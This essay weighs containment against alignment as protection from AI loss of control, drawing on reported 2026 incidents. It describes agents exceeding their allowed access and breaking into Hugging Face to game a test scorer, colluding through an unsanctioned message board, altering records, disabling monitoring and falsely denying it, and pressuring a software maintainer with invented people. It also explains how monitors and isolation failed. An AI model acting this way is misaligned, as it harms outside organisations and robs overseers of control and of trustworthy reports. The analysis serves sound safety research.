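A review can also miss behavior that appears later. Anthropic had introduced a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use of Mythos Preview as an agent, but the most worrying behavior appeared only afterward, during monitored use. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, concludes that testing before deployment is necessary but can't be the main means of control. It recommends gradual deployment, live monitoring, and permission that the company has to renew, all of which can reveal a false premise after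 a safety argument has been accepted.

Months earlier, Mowshowitz had agreed with the release of Claude Opus 4.6, but he argued in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic's decision process was breaking down and wasn't on track to give reliable answers about Opus 5.

Clymer and colleagues wanted independent experts to write a "risk case", which concentrates on possible failures, alongside each developer's safety case, so that regulators could weigh the two as in a trial. A developer has an incentive to look for evidence that its model is safe, and its reviewers may not notice what the argument leaves out. An inquiry into the crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, had raised a similar concern about safety cases and proposed turning them into risk cases. Clymer and colleagues also wanted auditors to keep checking the safety case after release and withdraw approval if new evidence refuted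 it.

Companies' safety decisions still receive far less independent scrutiny than a case at trial. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) shows that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind put their main decisions through their own governance bodies, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and DeepMind's AGI Safety Council. Anthropic has since allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, to request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. This gives outsiders a formal role, but neither the Trust nor the reviewers are regulators.

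### Whether company practice refutes the doctrine

Critics of the doctrine can point out that developers sell highly capable models without having solved the problem of motivation. The developers admit that these models have misaligned tendencies, and they depend on monitoring, limited access and other restraints to keep the harm small. In Anthropic's formula, better restraints directly lower the estimated risk. Restraints matter most for known faults in its models, because the company can't argue that those faults are unlikely to exist.

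Developers' reliance on restraints is good evidence that they find restraints useful, but weaker evidence that the doctrine was wrong about safety. A company with products to sell would probably rely on restraints whether or not the doctrine was right, because it can add them this year and keep its revenue. Nobody knows how to prove that a large model has good motivations, so a company that required such a proof would have nothing to release.

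The number of frameworks doesn't add much evidence either. GovAI notes that Anthropic's first policy preceded those of 11 other companies, and that such policies became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Some companies now publish frameworks partly to comply with the law. Twelve similar documents may therefore reflect one influential example and a legal requirement more than twelve separate judgments about restraints.

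The frameworks have also become less strict about what happens when restraints are inadequate. METR found that early policies set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards were insufficient. Anthropic's later rewrite still allowed the company to pause but put more weight on plans and disclosure. If a company continues even when its restraints are inadequate, its decision to continue can't count as evidence that they were adequate.

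Defenders of the doctrine can find support in the same documents. DeepMind puts training for good motivations first. Clymer and colleagues expect arguments based on control to give way to arguments based on trustworthiness, and *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* makes the same prediction for manipulation. Anthropic does not confidently claim that it could contain a pervasively misaligned model. None of these texts proposes relying on restraints alone to make an AI far beyond the human level safe.

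But the companies haven't adopted the doctrine either. Yudkowsky wanted designers to understand an AI's goals well enough to be astonished if it ever tried to escape. Anthropic infers its models' motivations from their behavior, their resemblance to earlier models and their presumed inability to deceive its testers. Yudkowsky and Bostrom distrusted that kind of evidence because an AI with bad goals might produce it too. DeepMind's continuity assumption addresses this worry, since it implies that developers will meet weaker deceivers before stronger ones and can improve their tests in time. The companies rely heavily on that assumption, and their agents' behavior is beginning to test it.

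## How restraints have held up on AI agents in use and in testing

In 2026, several AI companies and a government institute disclosed that AI agents had gone beyond what their overseers allowed, mostly during tests. Most of what outsiders know about these cases comes from the organizations whose safeguards failed, though independent investigators examined the largest case.

### The attack on Hugging Face

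In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit flaws in software. The models ran as agents in isolated environments meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. They got past both limits and, starting on July 11, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' behavior during six days at OpenAI. Two of them work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They found that about 1,200 agents used a message board the agents had set up without permission, and about 700 of these took part in the attack.

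The agents were trying to get better test scores. Many had impossible tasks, so they looked for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. They expected the scorer to check how they had reached their answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the scorer made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing. OpenAI also found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

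Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task but joined it anyway. Of the 533 agents active on the board at the time, over 90% soon took part. Some even risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. One might expect this from Drexler's conditions for collusion, since many of the agents were copies of one model with a shared channel. A few refused to take part or tried to stop the transfer of private data, but the attack continued.

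OpenAI had tested the isolation beforehand, but the agents found flaws that nobody there knew about. One internal team saw signs of trouble in late May, but the people handling a related outage in early July didn't realize what those signs meant. They repaired the affected service by July 8 and restarted the tests, and agents regained internet access the same day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise reports that the company failed to act on several warnings.

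OpenAI had also left off protections that customers' versions have, to measure what the models could do. Its monitors, which scan a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, weren't running on these tests either. OpenAI later calculated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It also found that agents could be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions.

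Both results are encouraging, but OpenAI obtained them after it knew what to look for. Instructions also work partly by changing what a model tries to do, so the second result is only partly evidence for restraints.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. An alert on July 19 led OpenAI to the agents' activity, which it connected to Hugging Face the next day. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on an OpenAI talk, OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked for stolen credentials to be revoked and found they already had been. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on July 21.

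The agents had taken some private data and credentials from Hugging Face and gained control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data. It locked away the main model involved, tightened isolation and paused some training. Fortune (2026) reported that the pause lasted two weeks and that new monitors should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff must stop the run if they can't show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

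An hour is short compared with this attack, which lasted about two and a half days according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. An hour would be too long for an intrusion that takes only minutes.

### Simulations with a real internet connection

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search covered 141,006 runs and within two days found three incidents in which a Claude model had broken into a real organization's systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside evaluation company had left the connection open. Anthropic had also run the models without the filters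 and monitoring that released models have.

One model took credentials and accessed several hundred rows of a company's data. Another published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. The two organizations that Anthropic could initially reach had not noticed anything. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests and strengthened its monitoring. It also paused training, according to the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident database.

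The first search had missed some records. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported it in September. The company then scanned about 481 million records and had Claude read the 9.2 million that looked relevant. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Finding all four again is only weak evidence that the search was thorough, because a search that catches each such incident only half the time would still find all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴).

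Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. It later concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue. When researchers edited the records to make it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 usually went on attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. In a simulated version of its case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

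Closing the connection would have prevented all four incidents, but it would not have removed this fault in the models' motivation. The fault also weakened some of the monitoring. Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behavior, but monitors that read the model's reasoning afterward missed the Mythos 5 case because they too accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation. The same bad reasoning can therefore cause both an AI and its overseers to fail.

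Irregular was the evaluation company in Anthropic's first three cases. According to the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), it also ran tests in which a Meta model broke into one company and Google's Gemini broke into three. An Irregular spokesperson linked Meta's case to the problem that Anthropic had disclosed. Because the three competing developers relied on the same outside firm, competition did little to keep their safeguards independent.

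### Tests with restraints deliberately off

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave seven models a difficult cybersecurity task. It allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters to find out what the models could do without them. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff ran the task 122 times and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs (8.2%).

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Share |
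|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The ten runs weren't independent, since some agents found and used what an earlier agent had left online. This makes the difference between Mythos 5 and the other models harder to interpret. The 44 clean runs also don't show that the other models would never misbehave. If they misbehaved in 6.6% of runs, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no case in 44 runs.

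In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure its maintainer, who refused. AISI found no resulting harm but thought that several attempts had nearly succeeded. The Associated Press reports that Anthropic's own review, published in October, found it very hard to turn the model away from the attack once it had begun.

The unsanctioned actions took place between July 25 and July 28. On July 28, AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic, and staff stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI now plans to monitor such tests live and to require a reason for any internet access. OpenAI pointed out in its account that the agents had received no explicit rules about how to use that access. A separate barrier separated the agents from AISI's other systems, but none tried to cross it, so the case shows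 little about how strong it was.

AISI's case also shows a conflict within safety testing. Company safety frameworks depend on knowing the most dangerous things a model can do, and testers often remove safeguards to find out. A new model may therefore be least restrained when its developers know least about it.

### Agents at work inside OpenAI

Some failures happened in everyday use. OpenAI gave a few employees access to a model built to work on its own for very long periods. It kept trying when it met a barrier, whereas earlier models usually gave up. In one case, it spent an hour finding a way past its isolation and then posted research results on a public website, although its user had told it to share them only inside the company. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other people had already seen the results and later used them.

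OpenAI noticed the problem because it was monitoring the model, and it paused internal access while it made the changes described in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). Staff used the failures to write new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions for longer. They also built a monitor that follows a whole series of actions, because a series of harmless-looking steps can have a harmful result. When staff replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior. OpenAI rated everything the safeguards missed as low in severity, including an unjustified attempt by the model to enter other employees' computing resources. It then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

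This is a good example of learning from a failure that people survived. But OpenAI published it on July 20, the same day it linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. It had learned how persistent its models could be and improved monitoring in one setting, but left tests of similar models unmonitored in another.

In October, OpenAI reported two cases in which agents weakened monitoring. According to ABC Audio's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), one agent switched off automatic alerts to the security team while making a repair. The other removed a program's connection to a monitor and falsely told its user that it hadn't. Both had considered whether to keep the safeguards, but took ordinary coding instructions as permission to weaken them. *AI агентите ја презедоа контролата*, from the Macedonian outlet Denar, cites CNBC and adds that monitoring kept recording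 in the first case and that OpenAI put neither case in its most serious category; no harm was reported.

These two cases are small, but they confirm the earlier concern that an AI maintaining its company's software can also weaken its safeguards.

### The state of each restraint

The table separates the main barrier from the other safeguards. Where Anthropic gave only the month of an incident, the figure is a range.

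| Case | Main barrier | Other safeguards | Days from event to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | Present, but agents got past it | Some deliberately off, monitors not running | 54 from first internet access to the alert, 8 from the break-in |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | Misconfigured | Deliberately off | 85 to 114 for the earliest |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | Misconfigured | Filters deliberately off | About 180 to 240 |
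| Meta | Misconfigured | Not published | Not published |
| AISI | Internet access deliberately open | Filters deliberately off | 3 |
| OpenAI's long-running model | Present, but the model got past it | Monitoring present | Not published |
| OpenAI's October cases | Monitoring present, but agents weakened it | Records continued in one case | Not published |

AISI had the most open setup and the shortest known delay. Its staff noticed the problem early because someone was watching the traffic. Anthropic did not look because it assumed that its simulations were sealed. The 54 days in the first row leave out an earlier discovery by one OpenAI team, which had seen the warning signs in May, but the company didn't act on them.

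### What each side can take from the cases

Defenders of the doctrine can point out that OpenAI's agents returned the same day, after the repair, which fits Yudkowsky's argument from search. The agents were also far less intelligent than the superintelligence he had in mind. Human error made matters worse, as he would have expected, because a safeguard that depends on a correct setting fails when someone gets it wrong.

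Anthropic drew a similar lesson when it wrote that Claude should behave well even if other protections fail. One of the Hugging Face investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get". If later agents hide their actions better, overseers may not get another chance to learn from an attack like this. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the records they evaluated. The agents were trying to fool the scorer, not people, but human investigators rely on the same records.

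Critics of the doctrine can answer that people discovered these failures, survived them and changed their safeguards in response. In four of the seven rows, the barrier was misconfigured or deliberately open, so those cases show little about how well a sound barrier works. California's lawyers make a related argument in their complaint against OpenAI, though no court has yet tested it. They allege that the Hugging Face attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, which would mean that the company neglected ordinary precautions.

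The three OpenAI rows are harder for the critics to answer, because the agents defeated restraints that were in place. But none of these cases shows an agent defeating several working layers at once. When the long-running model got past its isolation, monitoring revealed it. The Hugging Face agents faced a barrier with no working monitor behind it. The cases are therefore strong evidence against relying on a single barrier, but much weaker evidence against layered protection.

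These cases also give no reason to trust motivation more. OpenAI and Anthropic had tried to train their models to behave well, and in nearly every case the trouble began when an agent pursued its task in a way its developer didn't want. Anthropic's models still had their safety training when their filters were off. So motivation, the doctrine's main defense, failed along with the restraints or before them. The doctrine's defenders can reply that nobody had yet given these models the kind of motivation they recommend. That is a reason for more research, but it doesn't give anyone a safeguard to use now.

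### Missing failures and missing successes

The known cases aren't a fair sample, because a failure enters the record only if somebody notices it and makes it public. Several became public because outsiders went looking. Google's three break-ins happened in May, but the company disclosed them only in September, after questions from *The Wall Street Journal*. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a nearly abandoned German website. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode.

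The number of incidents depends on who counts them and what they include. METR had documented 44 incidents with agents from major developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that companies and researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had admitted to losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed or outside researchers had found. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

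Cases where restraints worked also go mostly unreported, such as when a filter blocks an action or an agent meets a barrier and gives up. Without them, a count of failures doesn't show how often restraints hold. Suppose overseers know of 80 failures. If agents made 1,000 attempts to get past their limits, the restraints held 92% of the time. If they made 100,000, the rate was 99.9%. But if overseers noticed only one failure in ten, there were 800 failures, and the 92% figure falls to 20%.

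Undetected failures make restraints look better than they are, and unreported successes make them look worse. Nobody knows which effect is larger, and the published rates don't show which, because they come from very different conditions. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 8.2% of its runs, while Anthropic's first search found incidents in six of 141,006, or about 0.004%. AISI used one hard task with open internet access, while Anthropic searched a large collection of varied tests, most of which never reached the internet.

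Surviving these failures is also limited evidence of safety. If each of 80 failures had carried a 3.7% chance of catastrophe, there would still have been a 5% chance that none of them caused one. The most capable future agents may also be riskier than these were.

Regular reporting of both failures and blocked attempts would help. METR wants developers to track such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, OpenAI has begun a pilot program that gives METR and three other organizations access to experimental models, training data and monitoring systems. The company can withhold some material, and at least one of the four can study only models and training periods agreed in advance.

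### A release held back

In September 2026, OpenAI delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had safety concerns. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Reuters. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told reporters that the company has "an extremely high bar in terms of safety and alignment", the Associated Press reports.

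Poor results in a test of motivation thus led OpenAI to restrain the model's release. The company could keep the model from customers without first knowing why it overstepped its limits or how to fix the problem, and the delay gave OpenAI time to improve the model.

A model held back from the public may keep running inside the company, as with Anthropic's Model 2, and most of the known incidents involved models under test or in internal use. The first of the October cases came days after OpenAI announced the delay. In that case, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol, another model of the same generation, switched off the security alerts.

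The decision to hold back a model also depends on a test that reveals the fault. Anthropic's checks before release did not reveal misalignment as severe as the company later found in Mythos 5, so they gave it no comparable reason to hold that model back.
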